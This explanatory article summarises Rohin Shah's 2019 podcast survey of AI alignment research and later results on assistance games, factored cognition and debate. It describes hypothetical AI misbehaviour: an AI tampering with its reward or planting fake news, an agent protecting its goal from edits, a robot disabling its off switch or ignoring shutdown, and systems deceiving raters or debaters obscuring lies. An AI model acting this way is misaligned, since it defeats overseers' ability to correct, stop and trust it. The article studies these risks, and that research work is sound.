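# Rohin Shah's 2019 podcast overview of technical AI alignment

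## The two episodes and how they divide the field

*An Overview of Technical AI Alignment with Rohin Shah* is a two-part podcast interview about AI alignment, the problem of getting an AI system to do, or try to do, what people want. The Future of Life Institute, a think tank founded in 2014 that works on large-scale risks from new technologies, released it as part of its AI Alignment Podcast series. Part 1 came out on 11 April 2019 and lasts 1 hour 17 minutes. Part 2 came out on 25 April and lasts 1 hour 7 minutes. Shah spends most of the interview explaining other people's research.

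Rohin Shah, who does the explaining, was then a fifth-year PhD student at the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at the University of California, Berkeley. He had begun his doctorate on program synthesis, the automatic writing of computer programs, and moved to CHAI only at the start of his fourth year. He was therefore fairly new to the field, and more or less says so near the end of Part 2. He was qualified to survey it because he wrote the Alignment Newsletter, a weekly summary of new research that he started in 2018. It had more than 2,600 subscribers by December 2021, according to its EA Forum page. Shah later became a researcher at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory.

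Lucas Perry, the interviewer, was a project coordinator at the Future of Life Institute. According to the institute's *Beneficial AGI Participants* (2019), he had a background in philosophy and had worked on grants for AI safety. Shah had already been a guest once, in the institute's *Inverse Reinforcement Learning and the State of AI Alignment with Rohin Shah* (2018), but that conversation started from his own research. He returned a year after the overview, with the researcher Buck Shlegeris, for the institute's *An Overview of Technical AI Alignment in 2018 and 2019* (2020).

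The interview grew out of a talk Shah gave in January 2019 at the institute's Puerto Rico conference on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can handle roughly the whole range of intellectual tasks that people can. The programme in Gronlund (2019), *Beneficial AGI 2019*, gives Shah a half-hour slot on 6 January and lists Perry among the organisers. The podcast covers the same material at nearly five times the length.

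Late in Part 1, Perry asks what a listener could read for an overview of the field. Shah replies that he can't offer one that covers everything, "because that does not exist", unless one counts the podcast itself and the Puerto Rico talk. This slightly overstates the case, since surveys of the AGI safety literature had appeared by then. Still, his view carries weight because his weekly job was to keep track of what people in the field were writing.

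### Rewards, utilities and a machine that makes money

The speakers assume listeners know a few terms. An agent is a system that chooses actions in pursuit of a goal. Reinforcement learning is a standard way to train an agent. The agent acts, observes what happens and receives a score, and over many rounds the training shifts its behaviour towards whatever scores well. The reward function is the rule that produces the score. In Part 2 Shah compares the usual set-up to playing a video game. The player sends in moves and the game sends back what is on the screen, but nothing inside the game can change the player.

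Shah thinks of the reward function as a user interface, a way for a person to tell a machine what to do, and he thinks it's a poor one. It is better than programming every step by hand, which nobody can do for a task like recognising images. But anyone who writes a reward function is implicitly claiming to know the best behaviour in every situation the system might meet. He borrows the idea from human-computer interaction that most "user error" is caused by a confusing interface.

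A utility function assigns each outcome a number, which an ideal agent would try to make as high as possible. Shah uses "utility function" and "reward function" somewhat interchangeably, but the reward function is part of the training set-up, while the utility function describes what the agent itself is after, and the two need not match. His example is an agent that cares only about fetching coffee. Someone offers to change its utility function so that it will want to fetch tea. The agent should refuse, because a future in which it fetches tea is bad by its current standard. An agent of this kind therefore has a reason to protect its goal from being edited, which is alarming if the goal is wrong.

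The main example in Part 1 is an AI system that takes in stock prices and newspaper articles and decides which stocks to buy. Its reward is the number in a certain bank account. Perry asks why anyone should worry about the boundary between such a system and the world, given that engineers choose its inputs and outputs. Shah agrees that there's little to worry about with the systems of 2019. But a generally intelligent system would at some point read about AI and work out that it is one, with a reward that depends on a number stored somewhere. It could then raise that number without earning any money, either by overwriting the memory that holds it or by tampering with its own inputs, for instance by planting a fake news article that makes the reward function register enormous profits.

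Perry suggests the trouble is that such an agent would be unpredictable and changeable. Shah points to a more specific problem, which is that the reward function's designer assumed the inputs would stay within certain limits, such as being real articles by human journalists. The system's outputs can affect its later inputs, so it can push them outside those limits, where the reward function no longer measures what its designer intended. Shah concedes that he sees no "clear, concrete way" for a system to end up doing this. He claims only that a sufficiently intelligent system ought to be capable of the reasoning.

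### From organisations to approaches

Part 1 begins with a survey of organisations. Shah warns that his descriptions of other groups are probably somewhat wrong, because he works at CHAI and mostly disagrees with how people tend to characterise it. He says CHAI mostly publishes on how to get AI systems to do what we want. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), also in Berkeley, holds that nobody yet understands intelligence well enough and that theory has to come first. DeepMind's safety researchers are divided among several approaches, and OpenAI's among at least two. He describes Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) as having "no coherent direction".

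Shah cuts the tour of organizations short when Perry asks him to focus on CHAI. He says he would rather talk about the problem than the institution, because plenty of people outside CHAI work on it and some people inside don't. This seems the right decision, since sorting the field by employer would mislead a newcomer. Jan Leike and Victoria Krakovna both worked at DeepMind, on quite different problems, while some of the work on learning from human preferences was a joint effort between DeepMind and OpenAI.

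The interview then covers the approaches one at a time. In Part 1, Shah spends a few minutes on each, mostly explaining its aims, and then gives his opinion of it. Part 2 returns to them in more depth, in the order below.

| Approach | Aim | People and groups Shah names |
|---|---|---|
| Embedded agency | A theory of intelligence for agents that are part of the world they reason about | MIRI; Scott Garrabrant and Abram Demski |
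| AI that does what we want | Infer people's goals from what they do or choose, and help with them | Dylan Hadfield-Menell and others at CHAI; Jan Leike at DeepMind; OpenAI |
| Ambitious value learning | Find a utility function good enough for a superintelligent system to maximise | Stuart Armstrong (FHI) |
| Amplification and debate | Train ever more capable systems that keep trying to help their overseers | Paul Christiano; OpenAI; the research group Ought |
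| Limits on AI | Rule out catastrophic behaviour, without requiring that the AI do everything people want | Victoria Krakovna (DeepMind); Alex Turner; Jim Babcock and Roman Yampolskiy |
| Robustness | Make sure that a system which nearly always behaves well never fails badly | Paul Christiano; Ian Goodfellow |
| Interpretability | See how a trained system reaches its decisions | Chris Olah |
| AI services | Forecast what advanced AI will look like, and so which safety work will matter | Eric Drexler (FHI) |

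The podcast's division of the field into eight is somewhat arbitrary. *AGI Safety Research Agendas* (Shah, 2019), the slides of the Puerto Rico talk, lists five "main avenues": understanding AGI, limited AGI, robustness, helpful AGI and interpretability. The podcast gets to eight by splitting two of these. Embedded agency and AI services were both part of understanding AGI (the slide's heading was "What even is going on with AGI?"), and the second, third and fourth rows of the table were all part of helpful AGI. The older grouping shows more clearly that those three rows are different approaches to the same goal.

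Others at the conference divided the field differently. Krueger (2019), in *Technical Workshop Summary*, followed the workshop's own division into approaches that keep a human in the loop and approaches based on theory. The first group included amplification, debate and Drexler's AI services, and the second included embedded agency, side effects and verification. Shah sorts approaches by what researchers hope to achieve, whereas the workshop sorted them more by how researchers work. Shah's division is probably more useful for beginners because it prompts them to ask whether success at a given programme would be enough.

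The approaches differ a good deal in what they aim to do. Amplification, debate and ambitious value learning try to solve the whole alignment problem. The work on AI that does what we want is incremental, and Shah says nobody claims that its current techniques would scale up to superintelligent systems. AI services is largely a forecast. Shah describes interpretability and robustness as mainly supporting the other approaches.

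The overview also has gaps, which Shah acknowledges. When Perry asks about oracles, AI systems that only answer questions, Shah passes because he has read perhaps one paper on them. He says the standard paper is on his reading list, along with about 300 others.

### Robustness and the missing specifications

Shah begins his case for robustness by supposing that an AI system does what people want 99.9% of the time. If they use it to make a million decisions, it will do something else in 1,000 of them. If it applies its full intelligence to the wrong goal each time, some of the outcomes could be very bad.

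He immediately calls this a "super heuristic and fluffy argument", and it is, because it accounts for the number of failures but not their severity. A thousand poor film recommendations hardly matter. The number is a serious concern only where a single failure could be a disaster, and there the calculation understates the difficulty. If failures are independent, the chance that a 99.9% reliable system makes a million decisions without one is 0.999 to the power of a million, which is effectively zero. For an even chance of no failures, the system could fail at most about once in 1.4 million decisions, and for a 99% chance, about once in 100 million. Nobody can confirm a rate that low by watching the system for a while and counting its mistakes.

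So researchers look for methods that target the worst case directly. One is adversarial training, in which a person or another program looks for situations where the system misbehaves, and the developers then train it on those. Shah thinks interpretability would help a great deal with this, because an adversary that could look inside the agent might notice that it underrates a certain class of risks and search there first. Another method is verification, in which researchers try to prove mathematically that a system has some property on every input in a given range. Shah also wants such methods as a check on the other approaches. For example, a penalty for side effects may rule out catastrophe in theory, but it's an open question whether the neural network that training produces will respect the penalty.

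How far off all this was in 2019 shows in adversarial examples, inputs that someone has altered slightly so that a system misjudges them. An image classifier labels a picture a gibbon when any person can see that it's still a panda. Shah repeats a remark of the researcher Ian Goodfellow's: people have preferences about how to classify images, and machine learning has failed to capture even those. (He offers a more hopeful reading as well. People learn what a chair is by touching chairs as well as looking at them, so perhaps the classifiers simply need much more information.)

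Shah's main complaint is about verification. Before anyone can prove that a system meets a specification, someone has to write the specification, and the field had essentially one that everybody used. It requires every input within some small distance of a training example to receive the same label as that example, or f(x′) = f(x) for every x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε, where f is the classifier, x the training example and ε the distance. Most researchers took this as given and competed to check it faster. Shah grants that someone has to do that work, but he thinks it is much more urgent to ask how to specify that an AI system is trying to help its overseer, or that it will never do anything catastrophic. He doesn't know how to state such properties in a form that a verifier could use, "even given infinite computing power".

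In Part 2, Shah points out that a complete specification of what people want from an AGI would amount to solving the whole safety problem, so asking for one before starting doesn't help. Useful specifications would have to be partial ones that are easier to write down and still raise our trust in the system.

Shah says he doesn't think anyone is really working on verification with powerful AI in mind, though he adds that he might be wrong. He was at least partly wrong, since Ramana Kumar of DeepMind had presented this sort of work at the workshop before his talk. As Krueger summarises it, the system was an oracle that earns a reward only when its answer is erased before anyone reads it, so it gains nothing by writing answers that manipulate readers. Kumar reported verifying this design down to the machine code. The specification is partial in the sense Shah needs, because it concerns when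 the reward arrives and requires no theory of human wishes. However, it covers only the program around the AI, not what a trained network inside would do. In his slide on the future of such work, Krueger asks, "can we specify the right problems?", which is also Shah's question.

Still, Shah isn't sure that robustness is necessary. He thinks some people are cautious enough that you could make them far smarter and faster, let them think for many years, and still expect them not to do anything crazy. He also thinks an agent that plans over billions of years has a strong reason to avoid irreversible mistakes now. He says these ideas aren't well worked out. Both seem to assume that the agent starts with decent aims, because a patient, careful agent with bad aims would pursue them carefully.

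### One person and one AI

Near the end of Part 1, Perry asks whether any approach to alignment would blur the line between the human and the machine. Shah knows of none, but the question reminds him to add that everything in the interview concerns aligning one AI system with one human.

Perry restates this as a world that contains only the person and the AI. Shah corrects him, saying that other people are there, "but the rest of humanity is treated as part of the environment". The AI has to predict and deal with them, but what they want counts only as far as the user cares about it. Shah leaves open what happens when groups that disagree each build an AI that faithfully serves its own group, or when several AI systems have to deal with one another.

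Perry remarks that the full problem, with everyone included, is "just the question of civilization". Shah would prefer to keep the word alignment for the narrow problem and call the broad one something else, perhaps the beneficial AI problem. He is clear that solving the narrow problem wouldn't settle the broad one, because two rivals would remain rivals even if each had an AI that did exactly what its owner wanted.

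## What the main research programmes proposed

Even for Shah's narrow problem, in which one AI system serves one person, researchers in 2019 disagreed about where to start. MIRI wanted a theory of intelligence first. CHAI and several other groups worked on machines that learn what people want. Paul Christiano, who helped devise debate while at OpenAI, looked for training methods that would keep machines reliably trying to help as they became more capable.

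### MIRI's case for theory first

In Part 1 of the Future of Life Institute interview, Shah reconstructs MIRI's reasoning. People hope to build AI systems far more intelligent than themselves. By default the most intelligent beings decide what happens, so humans will stay in control only if they arrange it very precisely. Extrapolating from experiments, as engineers usually can, doesn't give enough confidence for a problem this hard. Any guarantee would have to come close to mathematical proof, and nobody can prove much about intelligence without a theory of it.

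This is a strong argument if a single failure could be final, because nobody could then learn from it. It is weaker on how the theory would help. Shah tries to describe how MIRI might apply a finished theory to a real system, but admits that his attempt "sounded kind of dumb even to me", since the theory doesn't exist yet.

MIRI's published work centred on embedded agency. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) explains it with two characters. Alexei stands outside his world, like the video-game player in Shah's comparison, and can hold all of it in his head. Emmy lives inside the world she is trying to change, so she is smaller than it and made of the same stuff. Existing theory describes Alexei well. AIXI, a standard model of an ideal agent, considers every computable environment it might be in, gives the simpler ones more weight, and picks the action with the highest expected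 reward. But no computer could run AIXI, so it could not exist in any of the environments it considers.

A theory that covered Emmy would need four parts, which overlap a good deal:

- Decision theory: how Emmy can choose the best action when her choice is just another fact about the world, and one that she or somebody else may be able to predict.
- World models: how she can reason well with a picture of the world that has to fit inside her head, and so can't be complete.
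- Robust delegation: how she can build a smarter successor, or turn into one, and trust it to keep pursuing her goals.
- Subsystem alignment: how she can keep her own parts from working against her. Shah imagines a component that earns its reward by predicting the world accurately, and so tricks the rest of the system into painting everything black. (He calls this a "somewhat weird story".)

Demski and Garrabrant show how badly existing theory can fail, using the example of an agent that has to choose between a $5 bill and a $10 bill. The agent knows its own source code and decides by searching for proofs. If it can prove that taking the $5 pays more than taking the $10, it takes the $5. Otherwise it takes the $10. Yet with enough time to search, the agent always takes the $5.

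The problem comes from the sentence "if I take the $5 I get $5, and if I take the $10 I get $0". Suppose the agent finds a proof of this sentence. It then takes the $5, which makes the sentence true, because in logic an "if" statement with a false condition counts as true. So a proof of the sentence would guarantee its truth. By Löb's theorem, if this can be proved about a sentence, the sentence itself can be proved. The proof therefore exists, and the agent finds it and takes the $5.

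Shah illustrates decision theory with Newcomb's problem instead. A nearly perfect predictor puts a million dollars in a box only if it expects you to leave a second box, which contains $1,000. Shah argues for leaving the second box. Everyone agrees on the answer to the $10 problem, but philosophers disagree about Newcomb's, which is more famous, so a newcomer may think its answer is a matter of taste.

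Shah agrees with MIRI that "we are confused about how intelligence works", and warns that he may have missed or misunderstood some of its progress. He also says that robust delegation resembles the alignment problem, with the agent in the position of the humans. The connection is closer than a resemblance, because Demski and Garrabrant list value learning and corrigibility among the open problems of robust delegation. Both of the other programmes therefore fit within MIRI's own account of the subject.

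### Learning what people want

Most people working on value learning started from existing systems. Shah complains that reward functions are a poor user interface because their author has to anticipate every situation, and this is a problem even for a vacuum cleaner. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) repeats a textbook example in which a designer who wants a clean floor rewards a robot for cleaning up dirt. The robot earns the most reward by dumping the dirt out and cleaning it up again, over and over.

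Researchers therefore looked for interfaces that demand less of the user. In inverse reinforcement learning, a person demonstrates a task and the machine infers a reward function that would explain the behaviour. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues see two flaws in this method. First, a robot that watches someone make coffee every morning could learn to seek coffee for itself. Second, the method assumes that the person acts as if nobody were watching, but doing a task efficiently is often a poor way to teach it.

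Their alternative is a game for two players, a human and a robot:

1. The human knows the reward function. The robot has only a probability distribution over the functions it might be.
2. Both players see the state of the world, and both act.
3. Both receive the same reward, which depends on the human's reward function.
4. The robot sees what the human did and updates its probabilities, and the next round begins.

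The shared reward leads the human to teach and the robot to learn, though the rules require neither. In a small example from the paper, the human makes two items, in any mix of paperclips and staples, and then the robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose the human values a paperclip at 0.49 and a staple at 0.51. Acting alone, she would make two staples, worth 1.02. But the robot would then conclude that she much prefers staples and make 90 of them, worth 45.9. If she instead makes one of each, her own items are worth 0.02 less, but the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50. In *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018) found a way to solve such games with much less computation, and the same teaching behaviour appeared in larger games.

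Shah also credits this framework with an argument about off switches, which Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues made not in the original paper but later the same year, in *The Off-Switch Game* (2016). A robot considering an action can take it at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait, which gives the human a chance to press the switch. As an invented example, suppose the robot estimates a 60% chance that the action would gain the human 10 points and a 40% chance that it would lose her 10. Acting at once is worth 2 points on average, and switching itself off is worth 0. Waiting is worth 6, because she'll allow the action if it's good for her and stop it if it's bad. Her reaching for the switch is evidence that the robot was wrong about the action, so a robot that is working for her has no reason to disable the switch.

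The result depends on the robot being unsure and the human choosing sensibly. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't let the toddler switch it off.

Shah also points out that the robot might do better still by disabling the switch, stopping what it was doing, and watching people until it knew what they wanted. It could then go back to work with nobody able to stop it. The paper's model leaves this option out because it gives the robot only three moves. Shah says the plan sounds bad but may not be, provided the robot gives the true reward function a reasonable probability from the start. The robot would then keep learning until it found that function or one that was practically the same.

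He suspects that designers couldn't meet this condition. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, had already worked out what happens if they don't. The robot's uncertainty about the goal then protects people only from the mistakes that the designers allowed for. In one of Carey's games, the robot's reward function has a 10% chance of containing a sign error. In half of those cases, the error makes the robot count a loss of 50 points as a gain of 54. It then ignores an order to shut down, because nothing the human does could persuade it that the action is bad. This happens in only 5% of games, but the resulting losses average 2.5 points across all games, more than the human can hope to win in the other cases. Programming the robot to obey the switch unconditionally helps until the robot finds a way to avoid the situations in which the switch works.

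Learning from comparisons is simpler, and by 2019 OpenAI and DeepMind were trying it in fairly complex simulated environments. A person picks the better of two examples of an agent's behaviour. The developers fit a reward function to many such choices and train the agent on it. This works for tasks that people can judge but not perform. Few people could control a robot well enough to make it do a backflip, but most could say which of two attempts was better.

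Some work is too long or difficult to judge directly. Shah's example is an AI system that writes fantasy novels. Feedback would be very expensive if somebody had to read a whole novel each time. In recursive reward modelling, the developers train other systems to help with the judging. One summarises the plot, another comments on the prose, and a third describes how the characters develop. A person then uses this information to judge the novel. If a helper's work is also hard to judge, the developers can train more systems to help judge it.

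Shah also mentions AI systems that infer and follow social norms. People do this every day, but they are bad at working out one another's long-term values. The drawback he sees is that if a society is heading for disaster, machines that follow its norms will probably get it there faster.

Stuart Armstrong's ambitious value learning has the much larger goal of finding a utility function for a superintelligent system. The argument for it starts from von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem that anything with consistent preferences acts as if it had a utility function. A superintelligent system would presumably have consistent preferences, so people had better give it a utility function they can live with. Armstrong doesn't expect to find the single correct one, only one that is good enough.

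Behaviour alone doesn't reveal what someone wants. A person who eats a lot of sweets may like them, or may hate them and be very bad at acting on that preference. Armstrong therefore wants to use the algorithm that the brain runs as well as the behaviour it produces. Even then, human preferences are inconsistent, and a machine could change them. An injection of heroin would probably make someone want heroin, so this might qualify as a success for a system that simply satisfies preferences. Shah adds that even with a good utility function, someone would still have to build a system that maximised it.

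### Trying to help

Shah says that he is most excited about corrigibility, which he summarises as trying to help the overseer. A corrigible system might buy you apples when you wanted oranges, as long as it honestly thought you wanted apples. The example comes from Christiano's *Clarifying "AI Alignment"* (2018), where it illustrates the word "aligned". "Corrigible" originally had a narrower meaning, which Nate Soares and colleagues used in 2015. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) summarises their corrigible agents as ones that let their programmers alter them or turn them off, don't deceive or manipulate the programmers, and tend to repair broken safety measures. Shah instead defines corrigibility by motive and expects the good behaviour to follow from it.

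Shah favours aiming for a system that tries to help over one that always does, mainly because nobody can promise that a system will always help. A system's beliefs can be sensible given everything it has seen, and a new situation can still prove them wrong. He thinks such mistakes are probably not that bad, and that the worst outcomes come from a superintelligent system that applies all its intelligence to a goal of its own.

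Christiano had a further reason, which Shah leaves out. In *Corrigibility* (2017), he argues that the target is broad. A machine that pursues slightly wrong values for their own sake will defend the error and become its owner's adversary. A machine that is trying to help, and has only a rough idea of what its owner wants, still knows that the owner would like the idea to improve, so it accepts correction and builds successors that do too. It also needs to know very little about human values to predict that people don't want it to lie to them. It turns off when someone presses the button because that is what the person wants, without the calculation in the off-switch game.

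This seems to be the best argument in the programme, but it is informal. Christiano calls the 2018 definition "extremely imprecise" and says it's unclear how to apply words like "motive" to an AI system. Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, objected that a system might look corrigible while less capable than people, then reinterpret the same principle in some extreme way once it was more capable.

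### Amplification and debate

Iterated amplification is a plan for making a corrigible system more capable while keeping it corrigible. In Part 2 of the Future of Life Institute interview, Shah explains it with made-up capability levels. A person starts at level 5 but is slow. In a step called distillation, the developers train a fast system to imitate the person, but the imitation is imperfect, so the system only reaches level 4. In the next step, amplification, the person splits a harder question into sub-questions, gives these to many copies of the fast system, and combines the answers. Together, the person and the copies reach level 8, but they are slow again. The developers then distil the group into a new fast system at level 7 and repeat the process. Capability keeps rising as long as each amplification adds more than the next distillation loses.

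Debate uses competition instead. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes that two AI systems answer the same question and then take turns making short statements. A human judge then decides which system gave the most true and useful information. In Shah's version, the winner gets a reward of plus one and the loser minus one. The method depends on the claim that it's harder to lie than to refute a lie. If that is true and the two systems are about equally strong, honesty is the best way to win.

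In one of the paper's examples, two debaters advise a judge on where to go on holiday. Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice replies that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that the expedited service takes only two weeks. The judge might have overlooked the passport, but doesn't have to think of everything, because each debater has a reason to raise whatever the other left out.

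In 2019 the evidence for this was thin. Irving and colleagues had run one small experiment, in which the judge was an image classifier that saw a few pixels of a handwritten digit. When two agents competed to choose the pixels, the judge's accuracy rose from 59.4% to 88.9% with six pixels and from 48.2% to 85.2% with four. They also had a theoretical result that they treat as an analogy. A judge who can make only quick checks and sees only a proposed answer can settle the class of problems called NP, whose solutions are easy to verify. If two perfect debaters argue, the same judge can settle anything in PSPACE, a class that includes perfect play in Go with a limit on the number of turns. The honest debater might need an enormous amount of computation for this, a weakness that *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) addressed with new rules.

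Shah explains that amplification and debate, though they look quite different, both rely on the same tree of questions. The main question is at the top. Below it are the sub-questions that someone would need to answer first, and these split into further sub-questions until a person can answer them straight away. Suppose that every question splits into three and that the tree goes down ten levels below the main question (these numbers aren't Shah's). The bottom level then has 3¹⁰ = 59,049 questions, and the whole tree has 88,573. If each took ten minutes, one person would need about seven years of full-time work to answer them all.

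Each round of amplification trains the system to do the work of a tree one level deeper, while the human only checks a single question and the sub-questions directly below it. A debate follows one path from the top of the tree to the bottom, which takes ten steps in this example. One path can be enough because a false answer has to depend on a false answer further down. Suppose Alice misstates how many prime numbers there are below a million. Then her figure for the lower half or the upper half must also be wrong. Bob says which, Alice splits that half in two, and after about 20 rounds they are arguing about whether a single number is prime, which the judge can check.

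Irving and colleagues point out that debate has an advantage over basic amplification, because the human doesn't need to think of good sub-questions when the opponent finds the weak point.

Amplification also depends on distillation preserving corrigibility, which Shah calls an open problem. The hope is that the amplified group, which is more capable than the system it is training, can design a reward that the system can't game. This would help if the system tries to deceive the group during training, but it doesn't settle how the system will behave in situations that never came up. In *Corrigibility*, Christiano concedes that learned corrigibility is vulnerable to failure in such situations.

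The other open assumption is factored cognition, the hypothesis that people can break any hard task into small pieces and solve each without seeing the whole. Shah suggests a test that he thinks would be extremely hard, in which a group of people who know no differential geometry try to solve the last problem in a textbook on it. Each person gets only ten minutes, so nobody can read the book. If some kinds of understanding come only from reading the book, adding more people won't help, and amplification that starts from people with ten minutes each will have the same limit. The research group Ought was looking for the tasks that seemed hardest to split up, to see whether teams could do them anyway.

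Debate faces a similar doubt, since an argument may depend on ideas that the judge can't grasp in short statements. Irving and colleagues say that only experiments with people can settle this. They would accept a debate that ends with an honest admission that the judge can't decide, but they worry about a judge who can't follow the argument and picks the liar.

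## Where the programmes disagree, and the evidence since 2019

Shah hedges nearly every opinion he gives in the interview, but he and the people he describes disagree about some large questions: whether theory has to come before building, whether amplification and debate would require too many resources, whether advanced AI will be one agent or many services, and whether limiting and inspecting it can make it safe. Evidence since 2019 is relevant to all of these, though some of it is limited.

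### Theory first

MIRI argued that nobody could safely build an AI system far more intelligent than people without first having a theory of intelligence. In Part 1 of the Future of Life Institute interview, Shah says that people working on preference learning hoped instead that enough incremental progress would one day add up to a solution. In Part 2, he says he is glad that the field is no longer "mostly doing theory".

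By its own account, MIRI's research went badly. Shah mentions a second strand that he knew nothing about, because MIRI had published nothing on it. The work began in 2017, and MIRI's leaders were more excited about it than about anything else they were doing. In *2020 updates and strategy* (2020), MIRI's executive director, Nate Soares, describes it as an attempt to find new foundations for AI that didn't rely on the usual way of training neural networks, and writes that it had "largely failed". He wasn't sure whether to blame the execution, the difficulty of the subject or the underlying theory, but progress was too slow given how soon AGI might arrive.

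That verdict did not cover embedded agency, which MIRI was still developing in 2020. Of the public work that year, MIRI highlighted Scott Garrabrant's Cartesian frames, which describe agents without assuming a fixed boundary between agent and world, and Vanessa Kosoy's infra-Bayesianism, which covers reasoning when the truth may not be among the hypotheses an agent can consider. The theorists were making progress, but MIRI lost hope that they would succeed in time. Its strategy update of January 2024 put policy and communications ahead of research. In June, MIRI (2024) announced that the Agent Foundations team, including Garrabrant, would leave and continue independently. By December, MIRI (2024) was saying that alignment research, its own and everyone else's, had gone "far too slowly to prevent disaster", and that only an international suspension of frontier AI research was likely to help.

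Theoretical work continues elsewhere. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 461*, reports that alignment researchers from the UK AI Security Institute have joined with the theory group Timaeus to form a nonprofit called Sequent, which seeks techniques that give more confidence in the safety of superintelligent systems.

Learning from comparisons has spread from simulated robots to nearly every chatbot. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) call it part of the "dominant paradigm" for training general AI assistants. Under this paradigm, developers first train a network on a huge amount of existing material, then on examples of good answers, and finally reward it for the kinds of answers people prefer.

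This favours the people who started from existing systems, at least on what would get results, but it does little to answer MIRI's reasons for wanting a theory. Laidlaw and colleagues point out that a system can fool its raters into approving of unhelpful behaviour, so that training rewards deception. The system also has little reason to ask what the user meant, since it earns its reward for a single response. MIRI now says people should stop building, which follows fairly directly from its old view that safe building requires a theory, given that it expects no theory to come.

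CHAI's own framework has spread much less. Researchers now call the two-player game from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' paper an assistance game, and until recently they had tried it only on very small problems, mostly with ten or fewer possible goals. Laidlaw and colleagues built an assistance game with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. A person builds a house in a simplified version of Minecraft, and an AI assistant that can't see the plan tries to help. Each correct block that either of them places or removes earns a point, and each mistake loses one.

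A standard reinforcement learning method failed at this. The assistant's early guesses were mostly wrong, so it learned to build almost nothing. Rewarding it only for the blocks it placed itself helped slightly, but Laidlaw and colleagues warn that this could be dangerous, because the assistant might get more reward by stopping the person from building. Their method, AssistanceZero, trains a network to predict the plan and the person's next moves, and uses those predictions to choose the assistant's actions.

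The researchers then tested AssistanceZero with people. Each participant built the same house five times, once for practice and then under four conditions in random order. Participants rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, against 1.7 for an assistant trained to imitate a human helper and 4.0 for a human expert. Participants particularly liked that AssistanceZero learned from corrections. If someone broke one or two wrong blocks, it would break others.

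Assistance games now work on something larger than a toy problem. Whether they beat learning from comparisons is still open, because Laidlaw and colleagues didn't run the full version of that method. Learning from comparisons is hard to apply in their setting, since people can't easily judge whether a single step to the left was more helpful than a step up. Using assistance games to train language models is only a proposal so far.

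The experiment also bears on Carey's objection that a robot's uncertainty protects people only from mistakes its designers allowed for. An assistance game needs a model of how people behave, and errors in that model matter less in housebuilding than they might elsewhere. Models that assumed people pursue their goals almost perfectly built much faster than real people and predicted people's moves badly. The model that Laidlaw and colleagues chose combined planning with imitation of five people's recorded play.

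### The price of amplification and debate

Shah thought amplification and debate would probably produce corrigible systems if anyone could carry them out, but he worried that people might never manage to build the generally intelligent system both methods assume. He also worried that the methods might need so much computing power that economic pressure would push developers towards something cheaper. Christiano knew about both problems and was still optimistic, so Shah put little weight on his own doubts. Shah also vaguely hoped that ordinary preference learning, developed further, might produce corrigible systems.

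General-purpose assistants are now ordinary products, which mostly answers the worry about generality. The worry about cost has held up better. Developers took the cheaper route of training their assistants on people's judgments of whole answers, without breaking questions into a tree of sub-questions.

Ought (2020) tested factored cognition on Roger Ebert's film reviews. An expert read a whole review and made a claim about it that they were at least 90% sure was either true or false. The expert supported the claim with subclaims and each subclaim with short quotes, and another expert added quotes against the subclaims. Other people then judged the argument one step at a time, without seeing the review or the other steps, and the claim passed only if every step passed.

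People who saw only the claim did no better than chance. With the two-level argument, the method classified 69% of 49 claims correctly. It rejected 24 of the 25 false claims but accepted only 10 of the 24 true ones. The 69% figure overstates the method's accuracy, because Ought chose how to combine the judgments after seeing the results, and two other ways of combining them gave 59% and 55%. The judges disagreed so much about individual steps that Ought called the method "brittle".

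One of the difficult claims was that a film featured a group of high-school activists. The supporting quotes called the characters "rich kids" and "slumming brats". The reviewer meant immature adults. Anyone who read the whole review could work this out, but the details that showed it were scattered and hard to fit into a 200-character rebuttal. Shah's differential geometry example has the same problem, with a textbook instead of a one-page text.

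The two-level arguments also took 1,552 judgments, or about 32 for each claim about a single review, partly because Ought asked several people about every step. Amplification would give most of this work to trained models, but that is still a lot of judging for 69%. Ought expected deeper trees to do better but hadn't shown it. By the end of 2021, Christiano had turned to the different problem of how to get a trained model to report what it knows when people can't check the answer.

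Debate has done better, after a setback. A judge can settle a debate by following one path through the tree only if the honest debater can find the false step. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes how a dishonest debater can prevent this by breaking an easy question into sub-questions so hard that neither debater can tell which answer is wrong, even if both know that one is. The researcher Beth Barnes had seen such arguments in experiments by 2020. The earlier doubly-efficient version of debate avoids the problem, but only by making the debaters write out the entire argument, so debate saves much less work.

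The newer method changes the rules:

1. Alice, the prover, breaks her answer into subclaims.
2. Bob, the estimator, gives each subclaim a probability of being true.
3. Alice picks a subclaim where she thinks Bob is wrong, and says whether his number is too high or too low.
4. They repeat the process on that subclaim until they reach something the judge can check.

If neither can find a flaw, Bob wins. Alice therefore gains nothing by making her argument impossible to follow, since Bob can give her subclaims low probabilities and she can't show that any particular one is unreasonable. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest Bob can win on average against a dishonest Alice while using about as much computation as she does.

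The drawback is that Bob can also defeat some true arguments. An honest Alice is sure of winning only if her argument is stable, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of the subclaims don't much change the conclusion. Suppose (this example isn't theirs) that a conclusion needs 100 independent steps, all of them true. If Bob lowers the probability of each step from 100% to 99%, the probability of the conclusion falls from 100% to about 37%. An argument in which many pieces of evidence support the same point is much more stable. Brown-Cohen and colleagues compare this to a programmer who supplies enough tests that no single one matters very much. When every workable argument for a true answer is unstable, the method rejects the answer, which is safer than accepting a false one.

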